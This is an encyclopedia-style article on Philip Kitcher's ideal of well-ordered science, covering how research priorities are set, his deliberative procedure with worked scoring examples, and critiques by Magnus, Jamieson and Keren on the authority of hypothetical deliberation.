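# Well-ordered science and democratic ideals for choosing research priorities

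## How research agendas are set and why a democratic standard was proposed

Well-ordered science is a standard for judging which questions a society's scientists should study. The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed it in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) and revised it in *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011). *Biomedical Research, Neglected Diseases, and Well-Ordered Science* (Reiss and Kitcher 2009) defines science as well-ordered only if it pursues the goals that well-informed people, committed to engaging with one another's needs, would endorse in a democratic deliberation. Science meets the standard if its agenda matches the one such a deliberation would have produced, even if nobody holds the deliberation.

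A research agenda is the set of questions a society investigates and the share of resources each one receives. The shares matter as much as the questions, because a country can study two diseases and still prioritize one by spending a thousand times as much on it.

Choosing a question is different from accepting an answer. A parliament can vote to fund a study of whether a pesticide kills bees, but its vote has no bearing on whether the pesticide does kill them. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, mainly assesses Kitcher's account of how questions are chosen, because he considers the role of moral values much less controversial there. Longino, in *Science and the Common Good*, describes Kitcher's 2001 proposal as public control over the agenda and the applications of science "but not methods". According to Brown's review, Kitcher's 2011 book, *Science in a Democratic Society*,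 extends the ideal to certification, the process by which a community accepts a result as public knowledge. Choosing questions and accepting answers also overlap a little in practice. People who put a question on the agenda have to decide how reliable an answer they need, because extra reliability costs money that could have gone to another question.

### Who sets the agenda now

No single body sets research priorities. In the United States, the largest public decisions start with Congress, and the parties involved can be far apart, as in the 2026 dispute over funding for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports basic research across most fields outside medicine. The White House asked for about $3.96 billion for fiscal 2027, a cut of 55 percent from the $8.75 billion enacted for 2026. The House committee's bill would provide $7 billion and the Senate's about $8.83 billion. These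 figures come from *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, by Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group that opposes the cuts. As of early December 2026, the two chambers had not agreed on an amount.

Congress also influences how the total is divided among fields. For fiscal 2026, it told the NSF that funding for any directorate, one of the agency's main divisions by field, could fall no more than 5 percent below its 2024 level, according to FABBS's *Current and Recent Congressional Appropriations with SBE-Specific Language* (2026).

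Agencies make their own decisions within such instructions, and sometimes against them. *NSF Will Dissolve Its Social and Economic Sciences Directorate* (Almeida, 2026) reports that NSF leaders told staff in early April 2026 that they would close the directorate that had for decades funded economics, psychology, sociology, political science, linguistics and anthropology. The House bill does not mention the closure. AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* explains that the directorate shares one research account with the NSF's other research directorates, so the agency has considerable freedom when Congress gives no instruction. The Senate committee's report rejects the closure. Funding for a few thousand social scientists therefore depends partly on which chamber's position Congress adopts.

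Peer reviewers, the level below the agency, are working scientists who judge one another's proposals, typically by scoring them. Reviewers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, rate each application from 1 (the best) to 9, and officials weigh that score when they decide what to fund. A review panel can reject a proposal but has no easy way to prompt proposals on neglected questions.

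Firms choose projects differently. Reiss and Kitcher describe how multinational drug companies look for the projects with the largest expected return. They cite a 2003 estimate that a new drug cost about $800 million to develop, and count a disease as neglected when the number of sufferers, multiplied by what each could pay in a year, is less than that. Ten million patients who can each afford $10 make a market of $100 million, an eighth of the threshold. The cost estimate is old, but the same reasoning would apply to a newer one.

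Foundations don't have to satisfy voters or customers, so they can take up a field that governments and markets have left alone. In August 2025 the Gates Foundation announced that it would commit $2.5 billion by 2030 to research and development in women's health.

Scientists themselves also shape the agenda, by choosing problems within the limits of what the others will pay for. Kitcher's favourite case is the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, who early in the twentieth century worked on fruit flies instead of tackling human heredity directly. Scientists also learn to describe their interests in their funders' terms. The physicist David Goodstein, reviewing Kitcher's first book in American Scientist (2002), admitted that he and his colleagues had "adopted the embarrassing habit" of promising material benefits to study whatever they found interesting. He also saw the public's influence in the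 NIH's budget, which is many times the NSF's.

### From too many truths to a standard

All of this produces an agenda, but it gives no reason to think the agenda is a good one. Kitcher starts by showing that yielding truths is not enough to make an agenda good, even if science aims at truth.

There are endlessly many truths, and almost all of them are worthless. Brown (2010), in *Genuine Problems and the Significance of Science*, gives the example of his own office: one could write down true statements forever about its contents and their arrangement over time. Scientists want *significant* truths, where significance is whatever makes a question worth answering rather than merely answerable.

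Kitcher explains scientific significance by analogy with maps. A subway map distorts distances and leaves out the hills that a topographic map shows, but a topographic map is nearly useless for changing trains. Which map is better depends on what it is for, and no one could draw an atlas that served every purpose at once. Kitcher thinks that what counts as significant in science likewise depends on "a particular group with particular practical interests and a particular history". This is a premise of his argument, and philosophers who believe that some questions matter regardless of anyone's interests will reject it.

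The premise allows science to matter for more than its practical uses. In his 2001 book, Kitcher drew "significance graphs", which show how one question inherits its importance from another. A measurement, for example, matters because it tests a theory, and the theory matters because it bears on something else. These chains end either at a practical aim or at something people are naturally curious about. Brown calls natural curiosity "a weak peg on which to hang the significance of science", since people may not agree on what they find interesting. In 2001, as Brown reads him, Kitcher thought scientists could work out what was significant and give the result to the deliberators. From 2011 on, Kitcher defined significant problems as the ones that the ideal deliberation would pick out. This is a large change because scientists can no longer certify a question's importance before anyone else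 has been heard.

If a question's significance depends on people's interests, it matters whose interests count. In *Toward a Pragmatist Philosophy of Science*, Kitcher (2013) first excludes questions nobody should want answered, such as how to build the equivalent of a nuclear bomb from ingredients anyone can buy, and questions too trivial to pursue. Far more remain than any society could investigate, and the choice among them helps some people more than others. Money spent on a drought-resistant crop can't be spent on a telescope or a treatment for baldness. Society therefore needs some way to balance one person's interests against another's.

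As Keren explains, Kitcher doubts that anyone can defend an objective account of well-being, and he has no method for adding up different people's interests into a collective total. He instead asks what properly informed citizens would decide together. Keren agrees that a standard is needed, because even someone who thinks the present agenda is as good as any other must be measuring it against something. But he denies that the standard should be a democratic procedure. One can accept Kitcher's argument up to the point that people's interests conflict and still want a different way of settling the conflict.

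### Autonomy, planning and the majority vote

The autonomy of science is the view that scientists alone should choose the questions they study. Its main advantage is that researchers can usually tell better than outsiders which problems are ready to be solved. Goodstein, the American Scientist reviewer, defends it with an idea he got from the physicist Richard Feynman, that an important problem is one whose solution throws unexpected light on other problems. Some scientists have a taste for finding such problems, he argues, and "Democracy has nothing to do with it." Others, including the chemist Michael Polanyi and the American science administrator Vannevar Bush, argued that free inquiry serves the public best in the long run. Kitcher accepts part of this, and allows that ideal deliberators might back a risky project purely on the record of the scientist championing it. But he rejects the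 idea that scientists' judgement of what is interesting should settle the matter. He calls that a "throwback" to the early Royal Society, whose gentlemen could study what they pleased because little in public life depended on it. The evidence on results is thin on both sides. Kitcher observes that the NIH's impressive record came with unprecedented funding, so nobody can say that other priorities would not have done better. Goodstein replies that the history of science provides no control group. That is true, but it undermines his own confidence in the existing system as much as it undermines Kitcher's doubts.

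Under central planning, the state sets the whole research agenda. J. D. Bernal, an Irish-born crystallographer and Marxist, made the best-known case for it in *The Social Function of Science* (1939). He thought capitalist Britain was wasting its scientists because it spent too little on research, directed too much of that money to weapons and private profit, and had nobody comparing the whole effort with what people needed. He admired the Soviet Union for planning research alongside industry, but he wanted the plans to be flexible and scientists to help write them. Bernal was right that an agenda can be badly skewed even if no single grant is a mistake, and that only someone looking at the whole will notice. Kitcher's ideal deliberators also draw up a plan of research, and the practical steps he recommends begin with a survey of what science can now do and a review of human needs. Bernal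 would have accepted both steps, but he and Kitcher disagree about who should judge the needs. Kitcher holds that "there is no outside source of value" and that people have only their own and each other's points of view to go on, so a ministry of experts, however well-meaning, cannot stand in for those whose lives are at stake. The usual historical objection to planning is the Soviet state's suppression of genetics in favour of Trofim Lysenko's doctrines. Dictating answers is different from planning which questions to study, but the case suggests that a government that pays for all research will be tempted to do both.

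Kitcher uses the term "vulgar democracy" for setting the research agenda by a majority vote of uninformed citizens. Such a vote counts everybody, including people whose needs he thinks elite researchers can easily overlook, but he rejects it because of what he calls the "tyranny of ignorance". A voter who wants a treatment for her son's inherited disease might well vote against paying someone to breed flies, not knowing that this research could help lead to a treatment. Better information would help her. It would do less for a minority with a rare illness, because even a perfectly informed majority could outvote them. Kitcher therefore also requires mutual engagement, in which the deliberators have to understand one another's wishes and revise their own in response.

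The philosopher Dale Jamieson, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Science's Social Responsibility*, calls Kitcher's habit of placing himself between two extremes a "Goldilocks strategy" and says it lets him avoid the most plausible versions of the views he rejects. The criticism is fair for vulgar democracy, which hardly anyone proposes; American voters elect the people who vote on NSF directorates rather than voting on them directly. It is less fair for elitism, because what Kitcher calls "external elitism" is the existing arrangement, in which scientists bargain with the privileged outsiders who fund them. He objects that this bargain leaves out everyone who is neither a researcher nor a funder.

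A mini-public could bring in some of those people. It is a small group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who are briefed on a public question and then deliberate on it. Kitcher thinks it would be absurd to try to assemble representatives of every human point of view, but his 2011 book proposes citizen juries of roughly this kind. As Richardson describes them in *Philip Kitcher, Science in a Democratic Society*, the jurors would see how research is done, learn from the scientists, report back to their communities and perhaps arbitrate a few hard policy questions. Such a jury would have a few dozen or a few hundred members, and its verdict could differ from that of the ideal deliberation it imitates. Kitcher's jurors would mostly relay information between scientists and the public, but Richardson argues that democratic deliberation about ends requires representative bodies with the authority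 to decide.

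## The ideal deliberation step by step

Kitcher turned to an imagined deliberation after concluding that nobody could calculate the best research agenda. Calculation can work when everyone agrees on a single goal. In *Organizing Inquiry*, a chapter of the 2001 book, Kitcher describes the search for his family's dog, which had escaped a few hours before the local coyotes became active. Four people had two likely routes to search, and sending everyone down the likelier one would have been a bad plan. He then imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule and can use either a safe method or a risky one. They should split up too, and they may do so without direction, because a chemist who wants the prize has a reason to leave the crowded method for the other one.

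Science as a whole has no such goal. Any measure of the value of research would reflect today's ideas about which questions matter, and those ideas may change before the results come in. Kitcher also considers measuring the good of society by scoring each person's life on the freedoms and resources in it, adding up the scores, and subtracting something for inequality. He allows that someone else might make this work, but he doubts that well-being can be measured objectively and added up, so he starts from people's own preferences, in a society that already accepts democratic ideals.

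### The 2001 procedure

*The Social Organisation of Science as a Question for Philosophy of Science* (Eigi, 2016) reconstructs the procedure in detail. The part that sets the research agenda has six stages.

| Stage | What enters | What leaves | Defect it should remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | The wishes of every group in the society | Each representative's untutored preferences | An agenda that reflects only funders, researchers and the majority |
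| Tutoring | Untutored preferences; scientists' account of the options | Tutored preferences | Ignorance of what research could yield |
| Exchange | Tutored preferences; the wishes of outsiders | One list of goals, with weights | Indifference to other people's needs |
| Forecasting | The weighted list; possible projects | The chance that each project reaches its goal | Spending on projects that are unlikely to work |
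| Drafting | Weights, chances, a budget and moral limits | Possible agendas | Plans that are wasteful, unaffordable or wrong |
| Decision | Possible agendas | One agenda | Rule by experts |

A tutored preference is what a person wants from research after learning what each line of inquiry could yield and for whom. Tutoring should help with the voter who sees no point in breeding flies. Kitcher also means it to address what he calls "false consciousness", in which researchers promote a worthwhile project with a misleading promise because they expect the public not to care about the real reason for it. David Goodstein admitted doing this. If the public understood the real reason, researchers would have less cause to mislead them.

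Some people might be impossible to tutor. Magnus (2008), in *Regarding scientific significance*, imagines a religious zealot who regards science as the enemy of faith and wouldn't believe the scientists' reports. He also imagines a woman who has built her whole identity around astrology. If she accepted that Mercury is basically a ball of hot rock, she might no longer be the same person in any sense that matters, so it is unclear whose preferences her idealized self would express. Magnus concludes that the deliberation has to leave such people out. He doesn't think this restriction is terribly prohibitive, but it is still awkward for a procedure that is supposed to represent everybody.

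The exchange requires mutual engagement, which means each deliberator accepts that the others have as much right to pursue their aspirations as he or she does. This is more demanding than bargaining, in which people find out what others want only to see what they can get from them. According to *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem* (Larroulet Philippi, 2019), Kitcher treats tutoring as a "cognitive restriction" on the deliberators and mutual engagement as an "affective" one. Without both, the deliberators would be "myopic voters choosing in ignorance of the possibilities" and absorbed in their own wishes. After revising their preferences twice, they draw up a common list of goals and weight each one. They try for consensus, and vote if they can't reach it.

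### Significance graphs

Much of what the scientists teach is how one question bears on another, and Kitcher's significance graphs are meant to show these connections. The items in a graph can be questions, claims, techniques, equipment or parts of nature. An arrow from one item to another means that the second inherits importance from the first.

Magnus draws a small graph of the questions in syphilis research before anyone had found the bacterium responsible. At the top is the question of how to keep people healthy. Arrows run from it to the questions it makes important, which are what causes syphilis and how to treat it. Arrows run from these in turn to a question that sounds trivial, how cases vary with climate and season. Researchers studied the seasons because a pattern might have pointed to the cause or the treatment. Once they had found the bacterium, the arrows to the seasonal question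 went away, because its answer, though still true, no longer mattered much.

A graph like this can't set an agenda, because it shows that a question matters but not how much, and people may disagree about which questions belong at the top. Magnus reads the deliberation as Kitcher's way of settling both. The philosopher Jeremy Simon had instead taken the graph to be the deliberation's final product, so that a question would be significant only if the deliberators had put it there. Magnus replies that the deliberators pick only the top questions, the ones that matter for their own sake, and that experts work out the rest from the best science available. Magnus's reading fits the rest of the procedure better, since everywhere else the citizens judge which outcomes are worth wanting and leave it to scientists to judge what might lead to them.

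The graph reflects only the best science available when it is drawn. A graph drawn in Gregor Mendel's lifetime would probably have had no arrow from the nature of heredity to his pea plants. If the deliberators instead used a corrected graph with all the real connections, then, as Magnus points out, they would already know things they ought to be paying someone to discover. So "fully informed" can only mean informed about what people know at the time.

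### From the list to an agenda

Experts next estimate how likely each project is to deliver what the deliberators want. Kitcher worries that a society with a good goal might back a poor way of reaching it. His 2011 book, quoted in *Well-Ordered Philosophy* (Jung, Kaiser and Seide 2013), describes how the deliberators would find the experts. They defer to scientists in general, who defer to a field, which defers to a subfield, which defers to individuals. If the experts disagree seriously, the deliberators receive every rival forecast, the grounds for each and the forecasters' track records. This is honest about the disagreement, but it leaves laypeople to weigh the evidence in the cases that specialists find hardest.

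A disinterested arbitrator then combines the weights and the chances into possible agendas for a given budget. Kitcher noted in 2013 that a line of research usually becomes more likely to succeed as more people work on it, at least up to a point, so funding everything on the list in proportion to its weight may spread the money too thinly to achieve anything. The agendas also have to respect moral limits, which the deliberators set by discussing whose rights research could violate. Dale Jamieson, in Issues in Science and Technology, remarks that Kitcher says little about how they would do this.

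The deliberators make the final choice after experts have told them what is likely to work and the arbitrator has told them what is affordable. Neither the experts nor the arbitrator decides what the society should want. In Eigi's reconstruction, the deliberators also set the total budget, but Magnus thinks the procedure assumes that research has some value and leaves open how much a society should spend on it. When results come in, the deliberators use a similar process to decide how to apply them, with updated preferences and forecasts.

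### A worked example

Tutoring can change the result. Suppose, for example, a society has three research goals: a cancer therapy, a defence against a crop disease, and progress in cosmology. The deliberators divide 100 points among the goals, once before tutoring and once after they have learned about the options and listened to one another. The arbitrator has drawn up two agendas that cost the same.

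| Goal | Weight before | Weight after | Chance under agenda A | Chance under agenda B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer therapy | 80 | 50 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Crop disease | 5 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Cosmology | 15 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A simple way to score an agenda is to multiply each goal's weight by its chance of success and add up the results. With the untutored weights, agenda A gets 24 + 2.5 + 3 = 29.5 and agenda B gets 16 + 4 + 6 = 26, so A scores higher. With the later weights, A gets 15 + 15 + 4 = 34 and B gets 10 + 24 + 8 = 42, so B scores higher. The experts' forecasts are the same both times, so the ranking changes only because people's preferences have changed.

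The ranking also depends on the experts' estimates. They put B's chance of beating the crop disease at 0.8, and with the later weights B would stay ahead unless the true chance were below about 0.53. A modest error wouldn't change the decision here, though it could if the two agendas had closer scores.

The example gives the whole group a single set of weights, which skips the hardest step. Suppose the group has three members, and two give the goals 75, 5 and 20 points. The third comes from a region that depends on the threatened crop, and she gives them 0, 80 and 20. The average weights are 50, 30 and 20, so the group chooses agenda B if it averages. But the first two members each score A at 29 and B at 27, so A wins by two to one if the group votes.

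Averaging takes account of how strongly the third member prefers B, which she scores at 72, to A, which she scores at only 44. But it assumes that a point on her list represents the same strength of preference as a point on anyone else's, and nobody has shown how to check that. Kitcher has no formula for adding up people's interests, which is why his procedure ends with a vote if the deliberators can't agree. A vote doesn't require anyone to compare the strength of one person's wishes with another's, but it depends heavily on mutual engagement. It is hard to believe that the first two members would still give the crop 5 points out of 100 if they had understood what losing it would mean for the third.

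Mutual engagement may not protect people in every case. Jamieson describes a science policy that would bring enormous benefits to everyone except the very worst off, who would become slightly poorer and hardly notice. Kitcher believes that well-ordered science would not reduce the welfare of the worst off any further. Jamieson sees no reason why the ideal deliberators would reject this policy, unless one assumes from the start that they would. He suspects Kitcher of expecting the procedure to produce the results Kitcher already favours. This criticism seems right about the 2001 version, in which the deliberators have to respect one another's preferences but don't have to give the worst off any priority.

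### What changed in 2011

*Science in a Democratic Society* (2011) expanded the deliberating group from members of a democratic society who took account of what outsiders wanted, as in Kitcher's 2001 version, to representatives of all human points of view, including those of people not yet born. Kitcher later defended this change by questioning why research should be divided by nation at all. He argued that if each country may plan only for its own citizens, people might as well get a say in proportion to the taxes they pay. He also doubts that anyone could justify neglecting poor countries in a meeting where those countries had representatives. From the wider deliberation he derives his fair-share principle, that funding for comparably tractable diseases should be proportional to the suffering they cause. Future people are harder to include because someone has to estimate what they will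 want, which will depend partly on the research people choose to do now.

Kitcher also began to assign significance to problems instead of truths. Brown had argued for a change of this kind in 2010, drawing on the American pragmatists Charles Peirce and John Dewey. Peirce distinguished real doubt, which gets in the way of something a person is trying to do, from doubt that anyone can produce by writing down a question. For Brown, a scientific problem is significant if it disrupts a practice, and it is more significant the more important the practice and the worse the disruption. Even slight uncertainty about the side effects of vaccines is serious, because so much of medicine relies on vaccination. A problem that undermined the foundations of high-energy physics could also be significant, even to someone who placed little value on the field. A significance graph can't capture the difference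 between these cases, except by luck, because it only records which questions are connected.

Once the deliberation itself settled what was significant, the graphs became just a helpful way of communicating. Brown, reviewing the later book, says the graphs can still keep people from judging significance too narrowly.

The largest addition was an ethical test, which Brown calls ideal endorsement: people should accept an ethical conclusion if and only if an ideal conversation would endorse it. The conversation must include all present and future humans, and perhaps sentient animals. Its participants must be perfectly engaged with one another and aim at a serious equality of opportunity for everyone to have a worthwhile life. Kitcher bases the test on a speculative history of ethics, in which small prehistoric groups worked out rules together, as equals, to deal with the trouble that arose when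 people failed to care about one another. Ideal endorsement extends that discussion to the whole species.

In his 2013 essay, Kitcher says that a life goes well if it has a "theme", a conception of what matters that the person has freely chosen and can pursue with some success. He also requires the theme to involve other people and their projects and to aim at something that will outlast the person, though not everyone would accept these two conditions.

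Ideal endorsement gives Kitcher a better answer to Jamieson. Deliberators who aim at equal opportunity for a worthwhile life have a reason to object to a policy that makes the worst off even slightly poorer, although a small enough loss might not affect anyone's opportunities. The test also helps with Magnus's zealot. As Brown explains, Kitcher now rejects the values of religious opponents of Darwin because those values fail the requirement of mutual engagement. But both answers depend on building more into the procedure at the start. The 2001 deliberators bring their preferences and a willingness to listen, while the 2011 deliberators also share a particular egalitarian aim. Someone who doesn't share that aim has less reason to accept their decisions.

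The later conversation is also simpler. As Jung and colleagues summarize it, the deliberators learn about the state of research and form preferences, then compare and modify them. Next, with experts advising on what is likely to happen, they assess the consequences for their own society, the rest of the world and future generations. Finally, they try to reach a consensus.

### Curiosity and the agenda for basic research

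Magnus wrote about the 2001 version, but his main objection also applies to the later one. He starts from a theory of individual well-being, on which the best life for a person is the one she would choose if she knew all about every life open to her. The philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati objected that what people find important depends partly on the order and setting in which they learn things. There is no natural order in which to present all the possible lives, so there may be no fact about which one the fully informed person would choose.

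Kitcher's deliberators also have to learn about their options in some order. Magnus thinks the order may do no harm for some practical questions. A deliberator who eats bananas but has never heard of banana blight can recognize it as a problem once a farmer has explained it. Curiosity is much less stable. Students' interest in a topic depends on how the lesson is presented, and it can also depend on whether the class is before or after lunch, how warm the room is and whether it has windows. The ideal deliberation has no such physical setting or schedule. Magnus infers that there is no definite fact about how curious the deliberators would be about dinosaurs or distant galaxies. The procedure therefore can't produce a precise agenda for basic research, because what the deliberators want from that research partly depends on their curiosity.

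Suppose the invented example also includes an agenda C, which drops cosmology and has a 0.3 chance of producing the cancer therapy and a 0.8 chance of defeating the crop disease. With the later weights it scores 39, three points behind agenda B. Now suppose the cosmologist gives her talk on a hot afternoon, and the deliberators give cosmology 10 points instead of 20, with the other weights unchanged. Agenda B then scores 38, and C wins. If the deliberation has no set time of day, there is no right answer to whether B or C is the well-ordered agenda. But agenda A loses to both either way, with 34 points or 32, so the procedure can rule out a bad agenda even when it can't identify a single best one.

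Magnus ends up close to this position. He says Kitcher could keep curiosity out of the deliberation, but then the ideal would apply only to research with practical aims, and basic research would be left to people's curiosity. The alternative is to use the deliberation to judge what makes an agenda better or worse, rather than to define the right one. It wouldn't tell a government how to divide its money between space exploration and particle physics, but it would still support the complaint that research on a mild condition affecting a few people is crowding out research on a severe one that affects many.

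The indeterminacy might spread further than Magnus allows. If the order of the talks can change how much people care about galaxies, it can probably also change how they rank research on a cancer therapy against research on a crop disease, even when everyone agrees that both address real problems. Most bad agendas would still look bad if the order shifted rankings by a few points, but few judgments about agendas would hold if it shifted them by forty.

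Kitcher has replied to the related worry that nobody can foresee where research will lead. He says the deliberators would do what families do when planning for the future, which is make the best plan they can and revise it later. This is a reasonable reply about the unpredictability of nature, but it doesn't answer Magnus. A family that revises its plans usually has some idea of what it wants, and Magnus's point is that the deliberators don't have settled wants about basic research. Kitcher also says they might fund a purely theoretical question if enough people found it interesting enough to outweigh the practical benefits of other work. Jamieson, exaggerating on purpose, wonders what would stop them from "giving up on cosmology in favor of cosmetology", and if Magnus is right, their choice could depend on who spoke first.

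## Hypothetical or actual deliberation as the source of authority

The deliberation that defines well-ordered science is hypothetical, and Kitcher doesn't want anyone to try holding it. In 2001, in passages that Larroulet Philippi quotes, he wrote that a real discussion among the whole population would probably be "an extraordinarily bad idea", because real people deliberate imperfectly and at great cost. Institutions need only "invariably lead to investigations that coincide" with the ideal ones, so a committee of experts would suffice if it reliably produced roughly the right agenda.

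If a parliament votes to cut a research programme, the researchers may think the decision foolish but still accept parliament's right to make it. It is less clear why they should accept a cut because an imaginary assembly would have voted for it. The philosopher Arnon Keren argues that an imaginary vote lacks the authority of a real one.

### Whether the reasons for democracy carry over

In 2001 Kitcher justified his procedure by pointing out that his society already takes democratic ideals for granted. Keren replies that Kitcher rejects the same kind of argument about truth. Everyone values truth, but it doesn't follow that truth is the goal of science. Likewise, even if everyone values democracy, it doesn't follow that a democratic procedure should set the goals of science. People value other things too, and democratic procedures don't always serve those best. This reply doesn't refute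 Kitcher, but he now has to explain why people want democracy and whether their reasons also support consulting an imaginary democracy.

Some reasons for valuing democracy concern its effects. John Stuart Mill thought that taking part in public decisions improved citizens' characters, which an imaginary discussion can't do. Kitcher's citizen juries might improve the characters of the few people who served on them, but that would be a reason to hold juries, not to measure research agendas against an ideal.

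Another possible reason is accuracy. Under Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, if voters choosing between two options are each more likely than not to pick the better one, and they err independently, the majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. If each is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of 3 voters is right about 65 percent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. An imagined deliberation can satisfy Condorcet's conditions by definition. Keren objects that its accuracy is useless to people who are bad at predicting its verdict.

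Guessing what voters would decide can lose the accuracy gained by having them vote. Suppose the majority of the 101 voters picks the better option 98 percent of the time, and an official guesses the majority's decision correctly 60 percent of the time. If her mistakes are unrelated to theirs, she picks the better option in 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 60 percent, of cases, which makes her no more reliable than a single voter. The theorem also suits Kitcher badly because it assumes that one option is better whatever the voters think. Kitcher says there is no outside source of value, so there may be no correct ranking of goals for his deliberators to find.

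Keren suspects that the same problem affects every argument from democracy's good effects. If officials could get those effects by consulting an imaginary electorate, nobody would need elections. He admits that he hasn't examined all the arguments, and his inference has a gap. Someone could support real elections because they let people remove a bad government peacefully, and still use an imagined deliberation to judge the elected government's research budget. A standard for judging decisions doesn't have to produce the benefits of a procedure for making them. But then those benefits don't support the standard, and Kitcher needs another reason for adopting it.

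### Equality

Liberty and self-government can't explain why hypothetical deliberation should have authority, since people don't govern themselves through a vote that never takes place. Keren thinks equality is the best justification available to Kitcher, and that Kitcher's writing on the diseases of the poor suggests he would agree. But Keren points out that neglecting those diseases violates any plausible idea of equality, whether it concerns total welfare, the position of the worst off or an equal say. Kitcher's most persuasive complaint about the present research agenda therefore doesn't depend on his deliberative procedure.

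Keren then argues that no plausible principle of equality requires the agenda to match an imagined vote. If people's equal rights include a right to property, they may spend their own money on whatever research they like, even if a majority of ideal deliberators would prefer something else. This would cover much of what foundations and firms do. But a right to spend money in some way doesn't make it a good way to spend it. A rich man may be entitled to put his fortune into a cure for baldness, and a critic can still say that the agenda is worse for it. Property rights limit what a government may do to bring private research into line with an ideal, but they don't show that the ideal is wrong. They also have little bearing on research paid for by taxes.

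Keren's other example concerns knowledge that is worth having for its own sake and has no foreseeable use. Suppose two agendas differ only in how they rank questions of this kind. The scientists who have devoted their lives to those questions have more at stake than anyone else, so a utilitarian would probably give them more say. That seems right, but equal votes may lead to the same result, because mutually engaged deliberators would notice how much the choice mattered to the scientists and could give way to them.

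Keren's general argument is harder to answer, and it also covers publicly funded research with practical aims. Some principles of equality require a particular distribution of goods or well-being. The result of even an ideal democratic procedure depends on who happens to belong to the community and what they want, so there is no reason to expect it to produce that distribution. He contrasts this with John Rawls's original position, an imagined choice of principles of justice in which all rational people are supposed to make the same decision. Other principles of equality require equal political power. But people with equal power might vote to run their public institutions according to some principle of distribution, and that principle would then be the test for research, without a further imagined vote.

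This objection is convincing against Kitcher's 2001 version. His 2011 deliberators share an egalitarian aim, which makes an unfair result less likely. But the more their shared aim guarantees a fair agenda, the less the deliberation does to make it fair.

By 2011 Kitcher had also stopped relying on his society's commitment to democracy. He treated research priorities as one case of ideal endorsement, his general test for ethical conclusions. Keren replies that even if this is the right way to find ethical principles, those principles might favour a different way of setting research priorities. If the ideal conversation endorsed utilitarianism, for example, utilitarianism might favour giving extra say to people who invest their own resources in science, because that would encourage useful investment. Kitcher could answer that deliberators who had endorsed a principle wouldn't choose an agenda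 that violated it. But even if each deliberator is consistent, a majority can vote for a principle and then for an agenda that violates it.

### The comparison with an incapacitated patient

In *Science and Informed, Counterfactual, Democratic Consent* (2015), Keren considers a comparison that might seem to justify relying on an imagined vote. When a patient can't make decisions, the usual standard in medical ethics is to decide as the patient would have. If doctors are certain that an unconscious Jehovah's Witness would have refused a blood transfusion, they shouldn't give him one, even if it would serve his interests best. A public that knows too little about science to make an informed choice seems somewhat like this patient.

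The political theorist James Fishkin draws this comparison in defending deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a randomly chosen mini-public discusses an issue and then votes. The vote is supposed to show what the whole population would decide if it were informed. Keren mentions polls that guided energy policy in Texas, chose party candidates in Greece and ranked infrastructure projects in Wenling, China. He accepts that such polls may reveal what an informed public would decide, but he denies that this decision has the same authority as the patient's decision.

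His first objection is that a society consists of separate people. Following the patient's values at the expense of his interests sacrifices only his own interests, whereas following the majority's values can sacrifice the interests of other people. A person's right to run her own life doesn't include a right to have her values imposed on others.

Keren's other objection uses a puzzle about majority voting called the discursive dilemma. He presents it in logical symbols, but it could arise over research funding if three people had to decide whether to fund work on a disease:

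| | Does this disease cause the most suffering? | Should the disease that causes the most suffering get the money? | Should this disease get the money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Clara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each person's are consistent. The majority's decision conflicts with what follows from a principle and a fact that each have majority support, so it would be odd to defend following it as respect for the group's values. Kitcher's deliberators may resolve some of these conflicts while they look for a consensus, but they would vote on the rest.

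Both objections seem to count against real votes too, since real majorities also sacrifice other people's interests and contradict themselves. Keren answers that a community may have a right to govern itself, which it exercises through the decisions it actually makes. He quotes the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who wrote that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Signing a contract can give someone a reason to do what she otherwise had no reason to do, but the fact that she would have signed it in other circumstances can at most reveal reasons she already had.

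The patient is an exception because other people work out his decision from values he really holds. Keren doubts that the verdict of a deliberative poll reflects anything the public is committed to. That doubt applies less clearly to Kitcher's tutored preferences, which start from what people already want. It would be reasonable for someone to decide on behalf of the mother who votes against breeding flies, choosing as she would if she knew more about the research. But the comparison with the patient works only when she is considered alone, not when her wishes conflict with another family's.

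The authority of real votes also needs explaining. Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, observes that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, whereas most people have never consented to political authority. *Democracy as Uninformed Non-Consent* argues that democracies can't be a means of giving consent at all. Keren relies on a community's right to govern itself but doesn't defend that right. If that right exists, it would explain why a research budget passed by Congress binds the NSF even if ideal deliberators would have rejected it.

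### The imagined verdict as evidence

Keren still thinks the imagined deliberation is useful as evidence. If ideal deliberators would reject the agenda that scientific institutions follow, something may have gone wrong with the institutions. A person who disagrees with those deliberators should check whether she has given her own interests too much weight. But their verdict isn't conclusive, and Keren thinks a consensus of scientists, or possibly of philosophers, could sometimes be better evidence.

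He also suggests using deliberative polls to find out why scientists and the public disagree. If the public opposes research that scientists favour, but the informed sample comes to agree with the scientists, ignorance probably explains the public's opposition. If the sample still opposes the research, the scientists should consider whether the public distrusts them or has different interests. This is a sensible use of a poll, but the result could mislead if the scientists did most of the briefing, since the sample might have adopted their priorities while learning the facts from them.

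Keren gives another reason not to treat the imagined verdict as binding. If policy only had to match what informed citizens would choose, and officials could find out what that was, it wouldn't matter how ignorant the actual citizens were. Schools could teach creationism and news channels could mislead their viewers without making democracy work any worse. He thinks this is plainly false, and that the health of a democracy depends on how misinformed its citizens actually are.

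### Dewey and real engagement

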